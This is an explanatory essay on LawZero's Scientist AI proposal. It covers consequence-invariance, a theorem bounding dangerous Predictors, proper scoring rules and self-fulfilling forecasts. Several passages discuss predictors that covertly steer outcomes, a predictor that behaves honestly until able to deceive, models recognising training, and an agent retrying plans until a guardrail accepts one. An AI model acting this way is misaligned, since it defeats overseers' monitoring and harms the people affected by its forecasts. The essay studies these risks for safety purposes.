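LawZero illustrates the danger with the example of a footballer who has to predict his own team's results. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A network could learn to do the same if training rewarded it for predictions that came true after release. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so it cannot improve its score by changing the world.

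The Predictor still has to learn to forecast its own effects, because the guardrail needs those forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking hypothetical questions during training, such as how probable an event would be if the system announced a given number. The trainers pick the number, so the Predictor gains nothing by preferring one. They say that ensuring accurate answers remains an open problem. The 2026 paper adds a possible safeguard that splits the training loss in two. One part teaches the Predictor to explain past data, and the other teaches it to extend those explanations into the future but cannot change them.

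Some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose that announcing a 10% chance of a bank's failure keeps customers calm and the chance at 10%, while announcing a 90% chance starts a run on the bank and raises the chance to 90%. Either announcement would be correct. In LawZero's design, a separate program called the Scaffold chooses between them by a rule written in code that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

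### The symmetry definition

The paper also defines neutrality mathematically, using what it calls consequence shuffling. A shuffle exchanges possible worlds with one another. It must leave the past unchanged and turn each event into one with the same prior probability. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails on every fair coin toss after the Predictor's release.

Write σ for a shuffle. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every pair of queries that it connects,

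Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The exact posterior P_n has this property because Bayes' rule calculates it from the prior and the past data, and a shuffle preserves both.

σQ is the Predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled question. A training objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). The training process is invariant if an update from Q to Q′ is exactly as probable as an update from σQ to σQ′. Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the process to be invariant, but not the initial Predictor, because a randomly initialized network will almost certainly give asymmetric answers.

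An objective that rewards outcomes breaks the symmetry. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first makes heads more likely on some future toss, while releasing the second makes tails more likely. An objective that rewards heads scores the first higher. After a shuffle that swaps heads and tails, releasing the first makes tails more likely, so the same objective scores the second higher. An invariant objective would give both Predictors the same scores as before the shuffle.

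### The random walk and its limits

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The forecast that the system releases determines the odds of each step. If the system forecasts a 60% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 60%, and the same holds for any forecast from 25% to 75%.

All these forecasts are correct, so accuracy cannot distinguish a neutral Predictor from one that steers. For example, a Predictor could announce 75% whenever the marker is left of +5 and 25% whenever it is right of +5. Starting from 0, the marker would reach +5 after an average of ten steps, and every forecast would be perfectly calibrated.

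A shuffle that swaps left and right exposes the steering. Invariance requires

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z)

An invariant Predictor that outputs 75% at +3 must output 25% at −3. The Predictor that steers towards +5 outputs 75% at both, so it is not invariant.

The paper states two limits to this protection. The mirror leaves 0 where it is, so a Predictor that pushes the marker towards 0 from both sides passes. The protection also depends on how many shuffles turn an outcome into a different one that a query can describe, and the paper does not analyse that number.

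The second limit could matter a great deal for real harms. A shuffle can swap left and right because they are equally probable, but it cannot swap a 4% chance of injury with a 96% chance of no injury. It could swap the injury with some other set of circumstances that has a 4% probability, but if nobody can put those circumstances into a question, the condition does not constrain any answer.

### Dangerous Predictors

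The designers choose a harmful event H. The paper's examples include a system that escapes human oversight and a chatbot that causes severe mental-health problems in many users. They then compare a system that releases whatever its guardrail allows with one that never releases anything. The Predictor's residual risk is

log odds of H with the guarded Predictor − log odds of H with no releases

or zero if the difference is negative. Both probabilities of H come from P_n. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its residual risk is above a limit, A_safe, that the designers set.

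Suppose P_n gives H a probability of 0.1% with no releases and 0.3% with the guarded Predictor. The residual risk is then 1.10. If A_safe is 0.7, which allows the odds to double, this Predictor is dangerous.

### The theorem and its proof

Training starts from a random network and lowers the loss J, which is zero only at P_n. Almost all random networks predict badly, so any successful training makes good Predictors far more common than at the start. To exclude this expected change, the paper divides the range of losses into narrow bands and compares Predictors only with others in the same band.

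R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among randomly initialized networks. C_bad limits the factor by which training can raise that share within a band. The theorem says that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here is an invented example with three bands:

| Loss band | Dangerous per million before training | Increase from training | Dangerous per million after training | Share of trained Predictors in the band |
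|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | × 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | × 5 | 20 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | × 3 | 6 | 60% |

R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 5, so the theorem gives a limit of 20 in a million. The actual probability is 9.7 in a million, which is the average of the dangerous shares after training, weighted by the last column.

The general proof follows the same steps. Every trained Predictor falls into exactly one band, so the probability of a dangerous one is a weighted average of the dangerous shares in each band after training. In each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Each share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is their weighted average.

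This proof does not use consequence-invariance. The theorem would also hold for a network that developers rewarded for causing harm, but C_bad would be enormous. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were a million, the limit would be 1, which excludes nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once one assumes that training enriches dangerous Predictors only to a limited degree. Any reassurance it offers depends on the separate arguments that both factors are small.

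### Why the factors might be small

Bengio made an earlier form of the argument in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he said that agentic predictors are an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. But rarity alone doesn't prevent training from finding them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them because reducing the loss leads towards them. The 2026 paper therefore claims that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss and that no training signal leads towards them.

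An appendix gives a geometric reason for the rarity. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each query. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose there are a million dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm. Suppose also that a Predictor is dangerous only if those 100 dimensions contain at least 1% of its total squared error. On average, they contain 0.01%. The appendix's formula gives a probability below about 10⁻⁷⁸⁶⁰ that they contain 1% or more.

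Three things could offset this rarity: an initialization that favours dangerous Predictors, a large number of different harmful patterns, and clues that lead training to dangerous Predictors. Such a clue might be an unusual gradient, which the optimizer uses to change the network. Bengio and colleagues expect the effects of the clues and the number of patterns to depend on the 100 harmful dimensions instead of the full million, but they do not prove it. The initialization might even make dangerous Predictors less likely, because a network whose first estimates are all near 50% starts far from declaring dangerous actions safe.

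### Errors with a shared cause

The paper's most striking number comes from a guardrail that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the harm involves 100 users and requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, if each error occurs in 1% of Predictors, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It would be 1% if, for example, one Predictor in 100 had an internal feature that caused all of them and the others made none.

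A network uses the same weights to answer every query, so its errors are likely to share causes. The chatbot's conversations would also have much in common. A feature that registered growing emotional dependence as friendship could lead the guardrail to misjudge thousands of them. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses.

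Bengio and colleagues reply that R_shell is the actual share of Predictors with the whole harmful pattern, whatever caused it. They also expect a systematic misreading to raise the loss, because it would conflict with related statements. Defining R_shell this way keeps the theorem valid, but it means the number of wrong judgments is a poor guide to R_shell. The number of separate faults behind those judgments matters more, and a single fault might explain them all.

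### Errors that the loss barely penalizes

The geometric argument is also weaker if the loss penalizes some errors less than others. Suppose an error in the 100 harmful dimensions adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the loss as an equal error elsewhere. Predictors in the same band will then typically have squared errors 10,000 times larger in those dimensions, so those dimensions will contain about half of the total squared error. A share above 1%, which had a probability below 10⁻⁷⁸⁶⁰ when all errors counted equally, becomes typical.

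To cause harm, the errors would also have to understate the risk. If each error independently had an even chance of understating or overstating it, all 100 would understate it about once in 10³⁰ cases, but a shared cause could bias them all in the same direction.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this rarity can disappear if harmful errors barely change the loss. They require training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight, so that the loss reflects errors on them. LawZero also stresses that the objective directly penalizes the miscalibration that serious harm would require. But the penalty may be tiny, as it was for the rare bias in the hospital example.

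### Optimizers that predict well during training

An older online essay, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, gives a reason to expect capable predictors to be dangerous more often than random networks. A capable predictor chooses which inputs to use and which calculations to run, and training favours choices that improve its predictions. According to the essay, if the predictor later became able to improve its predictions by influencing people, the natural generalization would be to do that too, even if all its training data were fixed. Dangerous Predictors would then be more common in the low-loss bands, where the useful ones are, so their rarity among random networks with high loss would not reduce the risk.

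A commenter replies that training would remove such an optimizer while it was still weak. Before it could reliably tell training from real use, it would sometimes distort a prediction during training, and the next update would weaken it. The essay's author answers that the optimizer might predict honestly until it was capable enough to deceive.

This disagreement depends partly on how easily a network can recognise training. LawZero's *Research* summarises an experiment by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers either switched off some of a model's activations, as the training technique dropout does, or added random noise to them. The models easily detected the changes and identified the sentences where they occurred. Given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. The researchers discuss whether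 a model could use such traces to recognise that it is in training. Developers could avoid this clue by training without dropout, but there may be others.

### Can anyone check the premises?

Published criticism from outside LawZero has focused on the programme's earlier papers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines the earlier bound based on cautious theories, which holds only if the true theory is among the hypotheses. It argues that checking this condition would require the same knowledge of the world that the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

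A similar objection applies to the 2026 theorem. The product of C_bad and R_shell is an upper bound on how often training produces a dangerous Predictor, so showing that the product is small is close to showing that training is safe. Splitting the problem is still useful because researchers can study how common dangerous Predictors are separately from what training does to them, but the theorem does not make either question easy.

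### Safe according to P_n

The probabilities of harm come from P_n, so the theorem cannot protect against a hazard that P_n misses. The theorem therefore relies on the neutral prior and neutral data that Bengio and colleagues assume.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result about the limit of training. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches P_n, so the guarded system approaches the behavior of one that uses P_n directly. If that ideal system is safe, the trained system becomes safe too. This result does not use loss bands, but it does not establish how much training is enough.

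The limit result also requires guardrail adequacy, meaning that the residual risk of P_n itself is no higher than A_safe. The guardrail's rule does not ensure this, because it checks one release at a time. Suppose it blocks any release that raises the log odds of H by 0.05 or more. It will then allow 200 releases that each raise them by 0.01, and if the effects add up, these releases will together multiply the odds of H by 7.4.

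Designers could set a total risk budget and divide it among the releases, but they would first have to show how the effects of separate releases combine, which the paper leaves open. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In a hospital, withholding a warning could injure a patient, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

### Tests that could refute the argument

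To look for evidence against their premises, Bengio and colleagues propose creating many random networks, training many others independently, and grouping them by loss. Researchers would then search for dangerous Predictors, especially in the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. A high rate of dangerous Predictors among trained networks would show that the product of the two factors is not small, whichever factor was responsible.

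Researchers could also test whether gradients or other information available to the optimizer predict which of several Predictors with similar losses are dangerous. If so, training might concentrate on the dangerous ones by accident, and C_bad could be large.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If none of 3,000 independently trained networks is dangerous, researchers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. They would need about three million networks to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million. Sampling random networks would be even less informative about the low-loss bands, because almost none would land there. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics to sample these rare networks, but says that experiments alone cannot certify that R_shell is small.

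Researchers also need a way to recognise a dangerous Predictor. The definition uses P_n, which they can calculate exactly only on small problems. On larger ones they would have to use a substitute, and their results would leave out any hazard that the substitute didn't detect.

LawZero proposed these tests in July 2026. In late November, its publication list included no measurement of R_shell or C_bad, although the list was incomplete and left out the safety paper. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models, which would be faster but lose the mathematical guarantees. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already imitates people, so arguments about random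 networks don't apply to it.

The random walk would be an easy first test. Researchers know exactly how the forecasts affect the marker, so they could train thousands of small Predictors on fixed data, release their forecasts and count how many pull the marker towards one place. A high count would be an early warning, but researchers could infer little about larger systems from a low one.

### Evidence from training and evidence from outputs

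The argument about training applies to every query, including those no auditor would think to try, and does not depend on the Predictor behaving the same way during an audit as in use. But nobody has measured the two main quantities in the argument. An audit of outputs measures real answers, whatever process produced them, but only on the queries the auditors choose.

Bayes' rule can combine the argument about training with evidence from an audit. The argument helps to set the prior probability that a Predictor is dangerous. Suppose an audit detects 75% of dangerous Predictors and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. If the prior probability was 10%, an alarm raises it to 62.5%. If it was 0.1%, an alarm raises it only to 1.5%, and developers might dismiss the alarm as a mistake. If they believed the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, no realistic audit could change their minds.

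Developers should not start from such a low probability while the theorem's premises may be false. If there is a 5% chance that the premises are false, and 20% of Predictors would be dangerous in that case, the probability of danger is at least 1%, however small the theorem's limit is. If that limit is negligible, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 13%, and the probability that the premises are false from 5% to about 17%.

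## Comparing estimates with observed outcomes

Checking a system's answers against real outcomes gives the most direct evidence of its accuracy. Developers can ask the system for the probability of events it has no record of, wait for the outcomes, and score the answers. An estimator with wrong likelihoods can pass the agreement check, but its answers will tend to score badly here.

### Proper scoring rules

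A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. These are the expected scores for a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 70%, first under the Brier score and then under the plain difference between forecast and outcome:

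| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. The plain difference between the forecast and the outcome is not proper, because the forecaster does best by exaggerating to 100%.

If the event's real probability is f and the forecast is p, then

expected Brier score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

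The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. The estimator that swapped two likelihoods made the system report a 24% chance of harm to drinkers when 80% was correct. If the system did this for many drugs, and researchers later learned which ones were harmful, its average score would be 0.47, compared with 0.16 for the correct forecast.

A single average score is hard to interpret because nobody knows f(1 − f). A score of 0.16 could come from perfect forecasts of uncertain events or from poor forecasts of predictable ones. Developers therefore need to compare several forecasters on the same questions.

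### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability of p happen about a fraction p of the time. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster might announce 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and also be calibrated. Their average Brier score would be 0.09 instead of 0.21, where lower is better.

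A guardrail could be useless in the same way. If 0.9% of outputs were harmful and the guardrail estimated every output's risk at 0.9%, it would be calibrated, but it would block nothing at a 1% threshold.

### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Calibration can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose a treatment injures 13% of patients with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of all patients, and 3% of everyone else. The average is 4%, so an estimator that gives every patient a 4% risk is calibrated.

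*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group that a specified class of computations can identify, including overlapping groups. The estimator fails this standard if the class can identify patients with kidney disease. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes a weaker standard, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome. If 13% of kidney patients had the outcome, an estimator could meet this weaker standard by giving a random half of them a risk of zero and the other half 26%.

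Testers could include, as one of the groups, the patients whose treatment would stop if the estimate were high. This could reveal an outcome-directed bias, but only if the bias affected enough of those patients. This check would probably not detect the error in the hospital estimator that was wrong on one query in 10,000.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, extend the idea to other kinds of test. They use the predictor's probabilities to simulate an outcome for each person, then give a program A either the simulated outcomes or the real ones. The predictor meets the standard if, for every program A in a stated family,

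|Pr(A outputs 1 on real outcomes) − Pr(A outputs 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

This resembles a posterior predictive check with a whole family of test statistics. Dwork and colleagues define four versions, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits survival predictions:

- The board sees patients' files with real or simulated outcomes.
- It also sees the prediction for each of those patients.
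- It can ask the predictor about any patient, including invented ones.
- It can read the predictor's code.

The second version is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. For the first two versions, a predictor needs to be only about 1/ε² times as large as the programs that test it. For the last two, Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, that the necessary size can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction tools should be able to query the tools as well as examine past predictions.

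A predictor can pass even the strictest version without its probabilities matching P*. Suppose half of the patients are certain to be injured and the other half are certain not to be, but no program in the family can tell them apart. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% risk will pass, but it will fail if doctors later invent a blood test that separates the two groups.

### Passing a test without knowledge

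A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass some tests of weather forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give the example of a test that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the first day. After that, the forecaster announces 100% if the average forecast so far is below the share of rainy days, and 0% if it is above.

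Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then predicts with certainty that each day's weather will repeat the previous day's. The sum of the forecasts always stays within 0.5 of the number of rainy days, so after 100 days the average forecast differs from the observed frequency of rain by only 0.005. If rainy and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong, but the forecaster still passes a test that compares only these two averages.

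The ordinary calibration test is harder to cheat because it checks each forecast value separately. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can pass it whatever the weather does. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to every test that uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far and is very likely to pass anyone who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are.

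A forecaster can beat a benchmark without knowing anything about the outcomes. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) describes a test that passes any forecaster who gave the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten flips. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, assigns it zero probability, and raises the probabilities of the others slightly. The forecaster passes unless that sequence occurs, so the chance of passing is 99.9%.

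These strategies matter for a Scientist AI even if its networks have no intent to deceive, because developers could select for one by training networks to pass a calibration test or by keeping whichever version passes most easily. Requiring a certain Brier score is less vulnerable to these strategies, but it fails the second condition, because an honest forecaster of a fair coin can't do better than 0.25.

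Testers can also demand a complete theory rather than just a series of forecasts. A complete theory includes forecasts for circumstances that have not arisen, such as the chance of rain on Thursday if it rains on Wednesday. A Scientist AI could supply these because it answers conditional questions. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that an uninformed forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But according to Olszewski and Sandroni (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, no test that accepts the true theory is guaranteed to expose an uninformed forecaster within a fixed number of periods, unless the tester restricts the permissible theories.

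Pomatto works out which restrictions are enough. The tester must be able to find a prior over the permitted theories whose average forecast differs greatly from every one of them. Independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias meet this condition. Early flips move the average forecast toward the coin's actual bias, but each theory uses one fixed value, so a forecaster who doesn't know the bias has to guess it in advance.

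Forecasters can also be compared with each other. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that groups days by the combination of forecasts announced. On days when one forecaster announced 30% and another 70%, the rate of rain can match at most one of them. A true expert is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and an uninformed forecaster who faces a true expert has a chance of passing only under exceptional weather patterns.

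### Consistency and accuracy in the same forecasters

Researchers can use language models to measure how closely consistency and accuracy are related. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles, and were about events after the models' training data ended.

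The researchers generated related questions and applied ten consistency checks. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts. The table gives the correlation between these violations and the Brier score, where a positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Prediction platforms | News articles |
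|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation arises partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The researchers excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

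Paleka and colleagues next tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. They replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the consistent forecasts that the imaginary bettor's trades would have produced. If the model gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, for instance, the corrected forecasts would be about 45% and 55%. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their accuracy nor their results on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass seven of the ten checks, including those for opposites and paraphrases.

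Making forecasts consistent removes only the part of their error that shows up as inconsistency. If a system gives an event a probability of 50% and its non-occurrence 60%, changing these to 45% and 55% reduces the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005, whether or not the event happens. Forecasts of 24% for harm and 76% for no harm already add up to 100%, so the correction would leave them unchanged even if the right probability of harm were 80%.

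By 2026, language-model forecasters had become competitive with human experts, but they still contradicted themselves on related questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied a forecaster that used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, together with a news search. They tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, and restricted the search to articles that had appeared before each question. Its Brier score was 0.152. They then tried several ways of improving its forecasts:

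| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among exhaustive alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without further training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a language model to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

The first two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some inconsistency. It trained a smaller language model on the outcomes of earlier questions and a consistency penalty, and gave it the reasoning behind each forecast as input. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

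These results fit the experiments in which Schmitt and colleagues trained samplers with a consistency penalty. There too, the networks had another source of correct answers, a simulator. For a Scientist AI, real outcomes could partly provide those answers, but only on questions whose answers people eventually learn.

### Ruling out rare failures

Guardrails have to be reliable about rare events, which takes many trials to test. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

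upper bound ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and testers need around 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

For a medical guardrail, comparing estimates with observed outcomes could mean following 30,000 patients, perhaps for years. For the worst harms, such as a system escaping human oversight, testers can't let failures happen in order to count them. They have to use simulated or milder harms and assume the guardrail would do as well on real, severe ones.

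Some forecasts also take too long to check. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 consistency checks from questions that will be settled in 2028. Until then, testers can use the set to measure a forecaster's consistency but not its accuracy.

### Questions that the scores leave out

The 3/n bound applies only if the test queries resemble the queries a guardrail will receive in use. Suppose a guardrail fails on 1 in 10,000 test queries, and all the failures are on chemistry requests, which make up 1% of the test. Its failure rate on chemistry is then 1 in 100. If a laboratory uses it mainly for chemistry, it will fail on almost 1 query in 100.

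An agent that works with the guardrail could make the mismatch worse. If it kept proposing plans until the guardrail accepted one, it would tend to end up with one whose risk the guardrail underestimated, much as a sampler favours hypotheses whose likelihoods the estimator overstates.

Bengio and colleagues' accuracy guarantee has a similar limitation. They count an answer as a failure if the Predictor is confident when P_n is not, for example if it puts a risk below 5% when P_n puts it above 10%. They show that the share of such failures among the queries in use shrinks to zero with enough training if the Predictor approaches P_n on those queries. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries.

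Testers cannot score estimates for other questions because nobody observes the answers. Bengio and colleagues list people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as examples. Testers can score predictions of what a person will do, but different intentions can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who sends a false report, for example, may be lying or may have made a mistake. An estimator could therefore predict people's actions very accurately and still misjudge their motives. Testers can score judgments of motive only when they assigned the motives themselves, as in the proposed test with deceptive volunteers.

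### Predictions that change what they predict

Scoring rules also assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome. The earlier bank example breaks this assumption. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing after any forecast below 50% and a 90% chance after any other. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be self-fulfilling.

The two correct forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, and the same expected log loss. As in the random walk, a system with a hidden aim, such as helping a rival bank, could choose between them without worsening its score.

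In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence their outcomes. A forecast that remains correct after its release is called a fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a proper scoring rule can give a false forecast a better score than the only fixed point.

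For example, suppose the bank's probability of failure is 15% plus half the forecast probability. The only fixed point is 30%, where the expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecast of 0% lowers the real risk to 15% and has an expected score of 0.15. The false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict, reducing f(1 − f) by more than the forecast's error adds to the score.

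In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. They also found that, for events with two outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best forecast as close as desired to the truth if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities far more than equal errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

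Some forecasting problems have no fixed point, meaning that any forecast becomes wrong once it is released. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and prevents them. Otherwise, the government does nothing and many people fall ill.

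### Remedies for self-fulfilling predictions

Conditional forecasts solve the Covid-19 problem. The forecaster can announce that many infections are certain without social distancing but will not occur with it. Publishing these forecasts does not make either one wrong, because they affect infections only through the government's decision about social distancing. If they also led people to stay home voluntarily, the condition would have to include that behavior too.

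Scoring conditional forecasts is harder, because people observe the result of only one option. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 10%, and a doctor uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 5% chance but correctly gives B 10% leads the doctor to choose B, and has a better expected score of 0.09. Since nobody then uses A, no outcome tests the false forecast.

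Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this incentive:

- Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the decision-maker can choose at random, with at least a small probability for each option, so that any forecast might be checked. In medicine, this means sometimes giving a patient the worse treatment.
- *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses several predictors that compete in a zero-sum game. Making the outcome easier to predict then brings no advantage, because it helps the rivals just as much.
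- Boeken and colleagues score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. For the Brier score, this keeps (p − f)² and removes f(1 − f). Testers can estimate (p − f)² by multiplying the errors on two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast.

With the last method, the bank forecast of 30% would score better than the false forecast of 0%. But in the first bank example, 10% and 90% would both score zero, so the scores would still provide no basis for choosing between them.

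Developers can also avoid rewarding a system for the effects of its forecasts. In a procedure that Perdomo and colleagues studied, developers release a forecast, observe the outcomes, and fit the next forecast to those outcomes as if the first forecast had not affected them. When the process settles, it reaches a fixed point that depends on the starting forecast. If the first forecast for the bank is 40%, the next will be 10%, but if the first is 60%, the next will be 90%. The process could still lead to the bank's failure, even though no hidden aim influences the result.

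Bengio and colleagues keep the choice out of the network altogether and leave it to the Scaffold. Using the Predictor's answers to hypothetical questions about announcing a number q, which they call interventional queries, the Scaffold looks for values that satisfy

q = the Predictor's probability of the event if the system announces q

For the bank, it would find 10% and 90% and apply its written rule. If no value satisfies the condition, it can release the closest one. In the Covid-19 example, the closest value would be 50%, which would still be wrong by 50 percentage points, so a conditional forecast would be more useful.

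Another approach is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer. In that scenario, the answer cannot influence whether the bank fails. Developers could score these answers by withholding some of them at random and comparing those with what happens. However, an answer may mislead customers who read it, because it gives the probability of failure if nobody had seen it.

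Interventional answers are also hard to check. If the system always announces 10%, nobody learns what would have happened after an announcement of 90%. An estimator with an outcome-directed bias could exploit this by falsely predicting a 90% chance that the bank would fail if the system announced 10%, leaving 90% as the only consistent answer. The Scaffold would release the 90% forecast, customers would panic, and the bank would fail about as often as forecast. To expose the error, testers would need to vary the announcements at random, but they could not responsibly do this with a real bank. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Testers could hold back some of these results from training and use them to score the system's interventional answers.
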